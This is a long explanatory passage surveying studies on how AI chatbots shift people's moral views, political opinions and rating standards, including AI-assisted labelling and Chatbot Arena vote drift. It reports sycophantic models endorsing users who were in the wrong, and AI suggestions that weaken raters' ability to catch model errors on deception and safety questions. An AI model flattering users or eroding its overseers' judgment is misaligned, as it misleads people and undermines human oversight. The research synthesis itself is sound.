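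The list included abortion rights and gun restrictions as well as the death penalty and the torture of terrorists, so people had not simply moved left or right. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that a more deontological person would avoid endorsing anything that might be wrong, and so would leave things as they were. But every policy on the list was new, and the explanation would be more convincing if people had also become reluctant to repeal existing ones. The second half of the multiplication, the link between deontology and policy views, is also a weak point. Religious people, for instance, may both score high on deontology and oppose abortion, and assigning chatbots at random does not remove that link.

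Even so, this is the best evidence that talking to a chatbot can change a person's criteria, not only her threshold. Relative verdicts don't guard against a change in criteria.

### Influence that nobody intended

Most people who use a chatbot are not using one that was instructed to change their views, but training can also give a chatbot a slant that nobody asked for. Matthew Shu and colleagues looked for the effect of such a slant in a preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which 1,912 people read short accounts of two events in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a 1968 student protest for greater representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Some participants read summaries that GPT-4o wrote by default and others read the Wikipedia entries, according to *AI's hidden bias*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study.

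Although the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate, they differed in how they framed the events, and their readers formed more liberal opinions. An evaluator who tested the chatbot only for accuracy would have missed this influence.

One of the researchers called the effects "modest" and suggested that they could compound in people who often use chatbots for factual information. The experiment did not test whether repeated exposure adds up or people shift once and then stop. The comparison with Wikipedia also shows only a difference between two texts, since Wikipedia has its own framing, and a reader who learned about the strike from a trade union or an employers' federation would have picked up another. But people may remember the chatbot's version better. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI-generated historical summaries scored higher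 on knowledge tests than people who read Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts. If a text that teaches facts better is also slanted, readers may absorb the slant more readily too, though the knowledge tests did not measure this.

Nobody can say for certain which readers' political opinions ended up further from the truth. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a right answer. In one, people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small bias.

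The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it amplified the bias, classifying sets as "more sad" 65% of the time. When a person's answers are noisy, a program can predict them better by using any regularity it finds, including a slight tendency to say "sad". In an extreme version with random answers and a 3% bias, the classifier labeled every set sad.

A new group of 50 people then did the task with this classifier. They gave their own answer first, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. (In AI-assisted labelling, raters often see the suggestion before they answer.) On their own, these people had been almost unbiased, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the classifier, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave those answers before seeing the classifier's answer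 for that set, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

People paired with other people's answers showed no such rise, partly because those answers were less biased. The label also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the classifier was another person, the bias reached only 55%. It also reached about 55% when they presented human answers as an AI system's. So people may adopt more of a source's bias when they think the source is a machine.

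In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points made their estimates drift upwards, while one that was always accurate cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The same learning process can spread improvements as well as errors, so a chatbot that was reliably more honest than its users might raise their standards.

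Glickman and Sharot also measured awareness more directly than Teng and colleagues did, by asking people how much each algorithm had influenced them. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had moved their judgments by equal amounts. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong with the biased algorithm and thought they had discounted it, but absorbed its bias anyway. This is worrying for evaluators, because people usually assume that knowing a system is flawed protects them from its influence.

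Glickman and Sharot's last experiment, which was closer to ordinary life, used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When prompted for a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants viewed these pictures three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after, they chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after, while the choices of a control group that viewed abstract patterns did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether any of their effects lasted beyond the session, and none of their tasks required a moral judgment.

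### People who prefer the chatbot that flatters them

Flattery bears more directly on morality, because a chatbot that always takes your side will also take it when you have behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first put requests for advice to 11 leading models and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

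One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used 2,000 cases in which the forum had ruled against the person asking. The models sided with that person 51% of the time. The reported rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which were common. For general advice questions, the typical model gave a clear answer to only 885 of 3,027. The forum's members can be wrong too, but it is hard to dismiss how often the models sided with the person asking.

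In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect the people who read them. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or not to.

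| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got the flattering version with people who got the unflattering one. The effect was smallest, but still present, for real quarrels, where people already knew the other person and had presumably made up their minds to some extent. It also appeared in letters to the other party, where 75% of those who had read the unflattering version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

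Participants also rated the flattering replies as 9 to 15% better in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. They rated the flattering chatbot 6 to 9% higher on "moral trust", a measure of belief in its integrity. Many called it objective, fair or honest when it was only repeating their own view. People trusted a reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI system than when the same reply was labeled as human, but it changed their judgment just as much.

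Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and included no neutral version because, they explain, readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap arose because flattery made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them less sure. If criticism caused most of the gap, a flattering chatbot would leave people about as self-righteous as they were before. The experiments also had no follow-up, so the effect might have faded within a day.

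Cheng and colleagues warn that training on ratings like these could make models more flattering. But each of their participants saw only one kind of reply, so they rated it without a comparison. Raters who compare two replies side by side might notice the flattery, which would be worth testing.

### From changed people to changed judges

The moral-trust result is that people credit a chatbot with integrity when it flatters them. This alone doesn't show a shifted baseline, because people may have always liked agreement and would have given the same ratings the first day they used a chatbot. A baseline has shifted only if using the chatbot changed how people judge, and testing that requires their judgment of something other than the conversation they just enjoyed.

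The test would be fairly easy to run. After the live chat, researchers could show everyone the same transcript of a chatbot advising a stranger and ask whether it flatters him too much. If people who had just had eight turns of flattery were less likely to object, their standard for chatbots would have shifted. Lyu and colleagues could similarly ask their participants, two weeks on, to choose between unlabelled answers from the deontological and the utilitarian chatbot. If each group leaned towards the kind it had talked to, then a model could shape the standards of the people who later rate it. None of these five research groups ran such a test. The result is uncertain, because people can recognize in a stranger's conversation what they overlook in their own.

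The other difficulty is that Lyu and colleagues followed people for only two weeks after a single session, so their figures can support very different long-run forecasts. The deontological shift shrank by 28% in those two weeks. If it kept shrinking at that rate, only about a fifth would remain after ten weeks. But if people repeated the session every two weeks and it had its full effect each time, the shift would build up to about 3 on the standardized scale, far beyond where almost anyone in the study scored. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because the first ignores that people keep using chatbots and the second assumes that every later conversation about rules is as persuasive as the first.

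Longer experiments would help, but only up to a point. To measure the effects of five years of ordinary use, researchers would have to assign people chatbots at random and keep a comparison group from using any. Few people would agree to that, and those who did would be unusual. Records of ordinary use, such as those Anthropic has studied, avoid the artificial setting but lack random assignment, so researchers can't easily separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences in who chooses to use it.

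## Experiments on raters who work with AI suggestions

AI can affect a rater's verdicts even without weeks of conversation, because she may see an AI system's answer before she has settled on her own. A company that wants quicker or more consistent ratings may show her a proposed answer and ask her to confirm or change it, or she may paste the question into a chatbot without telling anyone. Either way, the company records the verdict as human and may use it to train or evaluate a model. If the question is whether a model flatters people too much, part of the answer then comes from the kind of system she is supposed to be judging.

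### How far raters follow a suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the fullest test of the first route, a preregistered experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 annotations. The raters read short excerpts from two sets of recorded community conversations, one with New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccines and the other with Bostonians talking about problems in their neighbourhoods. For each excerpt, raters chose all the labels that applied from a fixed list, which included "not wanting to get the virus" and "mistrust or skepticism". Choosing labels required interpretation, and raters working alone agreed with each other only loosely.

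Schroeder and colleagues took 200 quotes from each set and had five people label each quote. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. For the New York quotes, one group worked without help and three groups saw labels that GPT-4 had produced. Of these three, the first saw the labels as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, and the third saw the labels already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, and again on the Boston quotes.

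The share of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes that a majority of raters also chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the format. The share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Telling raters that the labels came from AI did little to deter them from choosing those labels.

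The suggestions didn't save time. Raters working alone spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quote, and those with GPT-4's help spent 66 to 79 seconds, though their form included an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The assisted raters were more confident in their answers and more certain that they had understood the task. About 12% of answers to the built-in comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the assisted raters don't seem to have been clicking through without paying attention.

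Their labels would have changed what a social scientist concluded. Raters working alone found only 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Raters who saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19, which moved this motive from the rarest in its group to joint second most common.

The assisted raters may have been right, since GPT-4 could have picked up remarks that people had overlooked. The experiment can't settle this because the only answers to check against were the raters' own majority labels. Schroeder and colleagues used paid crowd workers with no special knowledge of the communities, and say that experts might resist GPT-4's suggestions more.

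### Grading a model against labels it helped to write

Researchers often treat labels like these as the truth and score a model against them. The usual score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that appear in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

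This equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of labels from the model and the key. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either measure is low, so a model can't get a high score by putting the label on everything.

GPT-4's average F1 on the New York quotes was 0.47 when scored against the labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 when scored against the labels of raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the model itself had not improved. Its score rose most, from 0.20 to 0.76, on a label for the health education that community organizations provide.

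An invented example shows why this matters for drift. Suppose a company has a model mark which of 100 chatbot answers are flattering, and it marks 20. Raters working alone also mark 20, and 8 answers are on both lists, so the model's F1 against the raters' answer key is 16/40, or 0.40. Now suppose the raters see the model's marks first. They keep the 8 shared answers, accept 9 of the model's other 12, and drop 6 of the 12 that only they would have marked. The answer key now holds 23 answers, 17 of which match the model's, so F1 is 34/43, or 0.79.

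A year later, the company replaces the model with a worse one. Only 4 of the new model's 20 marks are ones that unassisted raters would have made. The new raters accept and drop answers at the same rates as before.

| | Answers in the key | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unassisted raters | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Old model, assisted raters | 23 | 17 | 0.79 |
| New model, unassisted raters | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
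| New model, assisted raters | 24 | 16 | 0.73 |

Against the unassisted key, the score halves. Against the assisted key it slips by 0.06, which the company could easily put down to noise.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recommends grading a model against labels it has influenced, but they expect this to happen more often as companies adopt systems in which people merely approve a model's output. Using a different model for the suggestions may not solve the problem. When the researchers scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, F1 was 0.62, well above what either model scored against unassisted people. The two models apparently apply the labels in similar ways, so suggestions from one would probably raise the other's score too.

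### Whether raters still catch the AI's mistakes

Researchers can separate good advice from bad when questions have right answers. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was being deceptive and whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They chose questions that both people and models often get wrong. Some raters worked alone, some saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, and some worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in.

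Overall accuracy barely changed. The majority of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters did better with help on the questions that the models got right, which roughly offset these losses.

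For oversight, the losses matter more. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions. Unassisted raters could have corrected it on 12.7% of all questions, and raters with its help on only about 7%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference.

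The alternatives were meant to help raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong. They rarely did, even though the candidates appeared in random order and without the model's ranking. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 16% of the time in a set of questions about values and 11% in a set about deception. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that training on human approval can reward answers that only look good. Such training can therefore make wrong answers more convincing to raters.

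Jain and colleagues also provide the best evidence that AI help can work. Their raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters were correct on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

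The researchers then tested ten ways of assisting the raters. Raters relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, the assistance helped if the fact-checker was right and did no harm if it was wrong. With that form of assistance, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that raters got about 85% of the difficult sentences right.

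The type of help may explain much of the contrast with Shi and colleagues' results, because raters given a quotation have to decide what it shows instead of simply agreeing, as they can with a verdict. On one of Shi and colleagues' fact-checking sets, raters who saw candidate answers that Sonnet had produced without a search engine were 26 points less accurate than raters working alone. The two studies used different raters and models, so they are only loosely comparable.

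AI critiques, which point out possible faults in an answer, fall somewhere between the two. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for errors in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Assistance can still be valuable on tasks that people do poorly. In Shi and colleagues' set on bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised raters' accuracy by more than 30 points.

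As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, even the evidence, which had been the best form of help, stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading forms of assistance began to reduce it. A company that tested its assistant only on new raters would miss this change.

### Raters who consult a chatbot unasked

Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI on their own initiative vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated pasting of outside text. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk of using it. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working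 together.

The best figures so far come from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of the workers' 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. The researchers detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't collect, so their true rate could be higher. The rate could be lower for Prolific workers in general, because many rarely use ChatGPT.

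This low rate is compatible with more alarming reports. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers about the written answers they had collected from crowd workers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 said they had seen AI-written answers. That figure would include a researcher who found two such answers among a thousand, so it doesn't show how common they are.

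If a company's raters consult AI without being asked at a rate of about 1%, this can't change the average verdict much. Suggestions that the company provides, by contrast, reach every rater on every item and all come from the same model. Unasked use would matter more in a small team, because a few people may do most of it. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A project with about 40 raters, like OpenAI's early one, might have two such people.

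The habit is also hard to spot. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector doesn't screen. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision on record and instructions that clearly forbade AI.

### Criteria that change while people grade

Reading AI outputs may be enough to change a rater's standards, even when no AI system has proposed a verdict. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they set up tests for one. The model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities mentioned in tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to decide on their criteria and grade sample outputs as good or bad.

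Participants found that they needed criteria to grade outputs, but could discover their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift" and describe two kinds. Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and some reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behavior. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

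People who add a criterion have often just learned something. One participant had not considered whether "#Nike" should count as a mention of Nike until seeing an output where it mattered, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The participant would presumably have wanted a rule from the start if someone had described the case then. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme once they see which mistakes students make. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports something similar when a program, rather than a person, added criteria as new errors appeared. The criteria became more comprehensive, and some guarded against answers written to game the test.

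The move from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. In the terms used for the rater of flattery, the participants lowered their threshold rather than adopting a new criterion. They may have realized that the strict rule was rejecting useful outputs, or they may have got used to a mediocre model. Researchers could test this by showing them outputs from a better model that always met the strict rule. If they then went back to demanding "all", their standard had depended on the quality of the model.

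Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, since each new batch of outputs could prompt further changes. This remains a conjecture, because they observed only nine people for one session each. The study does show that even experienced evaluators who are thinking aloud about what they want can begin to revise a standard within an hour.

### What frequent users notice

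Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that frequent users were much better at recognizing AI-written articles than people who seldom or never used AI for writing. Participants judged whether a person or an AI system had written each article. The four who seldom or never used AI for writing did little better than guessing. They identified 57% of the AI-written articles but also mislabeled about half of the human-written ones, and they were still confident in their answers. The five frequent users identified 93% and rarely mislabeled human writing, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. These results suggest that familiarity with AI does not only dull people's attention to its habits.

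The frequent users had received no training or feedback. They knew which words AI systems overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they recognized formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI systems do, whereas the others tended to assume the reverse.

This is a small study of a select group. The first batch of participants included a single frequent user, who did extremely well, and the researchers then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Several worked with text for a living, and people who edit professionally may be observant readers whether or not they use AI. The skill also didn't always carry over to new systems. One of the five identified at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those written by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers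 had instructed o1-pro to sound human.

The result still counts against the idea that heavy users stop noticing what AI systems do, since they scrutinized the articles better than other people did, at least for style. But Russell and colleagues asked who had written each article, not whether the writing was acceptable. Someone can immediately recognize a chatbot's compliment and still approve the answer because she thinks that is how chatbots talk. Frequent users might therefore notice that a model has become more flattering but judge poorly whether it has become too flattering.

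### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest safeguard is to show a rater the AI's answer only after she has committed to her own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which asking people for an initial decision reduced their over-reliance on AI advice. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators infer from a sentence whether its speaker must be, for instance, an adult or a vegetarian. The annotators label the sentences independently. A senior expert then reviews a selection of the cases in which a model disagrees with them, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it.

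This arrangement gets some benefit from the model without letting its labels anchor the annotator's first judgment. It also records both answers, so the company can measure how often the model's label changes the outcome. Gao and colleagues didn't compare it with a process in which annotators saw the model's labels first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion protects a rater's verdict on that item, but perhaps not on later ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first and still picked up the classifier's bias. A company would do better to withhold the AI's answers until the rater has finished the whole batch, or to keep some raters who never see them.

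AI can also affect the criteria before judging begins. At Duolingo, GPT-4o helped summarize the annotators' guidelines, and in the process the definition of "adult" widened to include professional, financial and civic responsibilities. Language experts reviewed the changes, but the annotators' independent verdicts still relied on a definition that a model had helped shape. Most of Shankar and colleagues' participants likewise let an AI system propose their criteria, and eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the proposals matched what they wanted. One who had not graded any outputs beforehand regretted it and said the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

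### Which effects reach values

Most of these experiments measured accuracy. Factual correctness doesn't depend on a rater's values, and researchers can use an answer key to tell when she has relied on AI too much. Schroeder and colleagues' labels are closer to the problem of value drift, because they depend on what a rater takes a phrase to mean. If suggestions can change which remarks count as "health education", they can probably also change which answers count as "respectful" or "flattering", though none of these studies tested that. Shi and colleagues did include questions about values, and when the favoured answer was wrong, their raters seldom chose the right one. But the researchers could observe this only because they had chosen questions with reliable reference answers, which disputed questions about values don't have.

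A rater can also record a value that she doesn't hold. In 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, AI supplied content for a subjective response, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. The workers' own opinions may not have changed, but a reward model trained on such responses would learn the chatbot's opinions, and anyone who read the responses as a survey of human values would be misled.

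To find out whether the raters' own standards had changed, researchers would have to remove the suggestions and check whether the verdicts returned to what they had been. Schroeder and colleagues assigned each rater to a single condition and didn't follow anyone afterwards, so their raters may have deferred to GPT-4 for half an hour without changing their own standards. Experiments on moral dilemmas have found shifts that last two weeks, but those followed a discussion of each case, not a list of suggested tags. If raters merely defer, a company can recover their judgment by hiding the suggestions, but if their standards have moved, their verdicts will then look independent and still lean towards the model.

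## Studies in which people judge the same items again later

The most direct way to find out whether a judge's standards have moved is to show her the same item twice, some time apart. If a rater passed a chatbot's answer in 2024 and fails the identical answer in 2026, either she or the setting has changed. Papworth's first condition for a true shifting baseline was evidence that the thing itself had changed, which is hard to get for AI behaviour. Repeated judgments instead hold the item constant and look for change in the judge.

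The setting can also change, though. She may be judging the answer alongside better ones than before, or the company may have reworded the question. She may also remember her first verdict and repeat it, or simply be inconsistent. People often give different scores when they rate the same thing twice, so a single repeat can't show whether her standard has changed or she was just tired. Random differences like these cancel out over many judgments, leaving any real shift visible. The largest study of this kind includes more than a million judgments.

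### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Zihan Chen, Lei Zheng and Di Zhu, uses the public voting records of Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a request, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't affect it.

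Companies often update the model behind a product's name, which makes it hard to check a complaint that a chatbot has got worse. The researchers therefore kept only votes on models whose versions do not change. Some were dated releases, such as the GPT-4 version labelled 0314, and others were models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024.

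In its simplest form, the researchers' calculation fits this line to the votes on each pair p:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = α_p + β × (months since May 2023)

Here α_p is the pair's own usual level, included so that the arrival of weaker or stronger pairs isn't mistaken for a trend. β is the monthly change within pairs, which the researchers estimated at 1.71 percentage points. That is fast, given that the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%.

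A simpler comparison, using the fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, gives a similar result. The share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% across these pairs, and it rose in each pair.

The site-wide figures don't show this. Voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and in 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved over that period, and a typical one from the end would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start, counting a tie as half a win. Voters seem to have raised their demands about as fast as the models got better. The steady share resembles the constant gap in the worked illustration, except that here the system is improving. The match may be partly luck, because the August figure covers only two weeks, and in the second week the share jumped along with a surge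 in traffic.

### Three routes to the same vote

The researchers describe a vote with two rules. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be her threshold. Then

"both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r

A wins if q_a > q_b, when the vote is decisive.

Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 4. With a threshold of 5, she votes for the better one. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both. She also rejects both if her threshold stays at 5 but she reads more closely, spots a mistake in the better answer and lowers her rating of it to 4, or if she asks a harder question and the better model gives an answer worth only 4.

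The researchers use "pickier" to mean either a higher threshold or closer scrutiny, and they say they can't tell the two apart from the votes. If voters were reading more closely, they should get better at telling a good answer from a poor one, and the stronger model should win more often. It did not in 2024, which is weak evidence for a higher threshold. The evidence is weak because the researchers worked out which model was stronger from the votes themselves, not from an independent check of the answers.

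### Absolute verdicts moved and relative ones mostly held

Among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, at about two-thirds. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of 1.9 points either way over the full seven and a half months. Meanwhile, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The share of ties barely changed, so almost all of the increase came from votes that would once have picked a winner.

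The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The researchers had few votes on a small set of models for those early months, so the fall may not mean much, but the claim that relative verdicts held applies only to 2024.

The flat line doesn't establish that only the threshold moved and that voters' criteria stayed the same. One reason is that a higher threshold can change the stronger model's share by itself. In a hypothetical set of 80 decisive votes, 60 concern easy questions and 20 concern hard ones that both models answer badly. The stronger model wins 42 of the easy votes and, because people choose almost at random, 10 of the hard ones, for a share of 65%. If voters then start rejecting both answers to every hard question, its share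 rises to 42 out of 60, or 70%. A rise like this could offset a small decline and leave the share flat.

The other reason, which matters more for values, is that a pooled share can conceal changes in individual pairs that offset each other, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose voters came to prefer warm answers to blunt ones. If the warmer model is the stronger one in half of the pairs and the weaker one in the other half, the stronger model's share might rise from 67% to 72% in the first half and fall to 62% in the second, leaving the average at 67%. To look for a change in criteria, someone would have to sort the models by a quality such as warmth and check whether the warm ones had started winning more.

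Still, older evidence from speech synthesis suggests that rankings last longer than scores. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), Cooper and Yamagishi gathered recordings from 187 sources, mostly synthetic voices that teams had entered in competitions between 2008 and 2020, and asked 304 new listeners to rate them from 1 to 5. Within each competition, the new ratings put the voices in nearly the same order as the original ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.89 and 0.98. But the average scores had moved, typically by between 0.1 and 0.8 points. The order of individual recordings, as opposed to voices' averages, was much less stable.

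The listeners in this test were different people, all native speakers of Japanese rating English speech, and each heard the old voices mixed in with much newer ones. The scores also didn't change more for older recordings. The gap was 0.33 for voices from 2008 and 0.77 for some from 2018, so the passage of time was probably not the main cause. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the differences to context, meaning the other voices that people hear in the same session. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers that average ratings from separate listening tests can't be meaningfully compared, and that two systems should be compared in the same test.

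### The same voters and new ones

Rejections could rise because individuals grow harsher or because harsher people replace lenient ones. These roughly match the two processes in fisheries, where a scientist may forget past conditions or may never have known them. The Arena records contain a scrambled identifier for each voter, so the researchers could look at both.

Within the 24,508 identifiers that had votes at least a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. In a stricter comparison, of the same identifier's votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, but only 11,642 votes qualified and the estimate is much less precise.

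Newcomers were harsher too. When only the first recorded vote from each identifier is counted, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived. New Arena voters apparently brought higher expectations than earlier arrivals, presumably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere, whereas new fishers in the Gulf of California expected less than their elders because they had only seen the sea with fewer fish. But people who found the site in its second year may differ in other ways from those who found it in its first.

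The identifiers are also a weakness, because they come from network addresses. Everyone in an office may share one, so a "voter" who grew harsher could be two colleagues who voted in different months. A person who moves from home to a café can appear as a new voter. These errors make it harder to tell whether individuals became harsher or different people were voting, but they can't explain why the votes as a whole became harsher.

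The researchers expected the change to be gradual, in keeping with adaptation-level theory, and they tested for a sudden effect. If seeing a strong model makes a voter demanding, voters whose previous comparison happened to include one should have been harsher in the next, but they were not. The researchers take this as a sign that voters' standard reflects a long run of experience, so one more encounter hardly changes it. The result would be the same if exposure to better models had nothing to do with the rise. The average strength of the models on the site climbed in almost a straight line, so one can't use the votes to separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months.

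### Harder judges or harder questions

People may have made harder requests over time, even though the models did not change. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot for a limerick may, a year later, ask it to find the fault in a long contract. If she then votes that both answers are bad, her standards may be unchanged. Harder requests would increase such votes by the same voter over time, as she learns what chatbots can attempt, and by newcomers, who hear about it from others.

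The records don't include the text of requests or answers, so nobody can check this by reading them. The researchers relied on labels that LMSYS, the organization that ran the site, had attached to each request. The labels included the request's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Adjusting for the labels lowered the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Among English conversations with a single request and no tags for complexity, problem-solving, code or mathematics, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

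This is good evidence that harder requests don't explain everything. But the labels are coarse, so a request for a ten-line program and one for a two-hundred-line program may get the same ones. Even combined with the length of the request and the conversation, the labels account for only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair. For the requests that recurred most often, which come closest to a fixed test, the estimate was 1.61 points a month, but it is too imprecise to rule out zero.

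The researchers also considered whether changes to the models or the site could explain the rise. A company can change the hidden instructions it gives a frozen model, or limit the length of its answers. Such changes would usually alter how long the answers are, so the researchers looked separately at dated models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The rise for these models was smaller but still clear, at 0.97 points a month. Programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, and between changes the rise was 1.03 points a month.

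All 28 such variations gave a positive trend, though its size varied, and only the one for recurring requests was not statistically significant. Around 7 August 2024, as traffic surged and a new top-rated model arrived, the share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points, five months' worth of the usual rise. Standards could hardly have risen that much in a few days, so a change in who was voting or what they were asking can evidently affect the share a lot. Without that last week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

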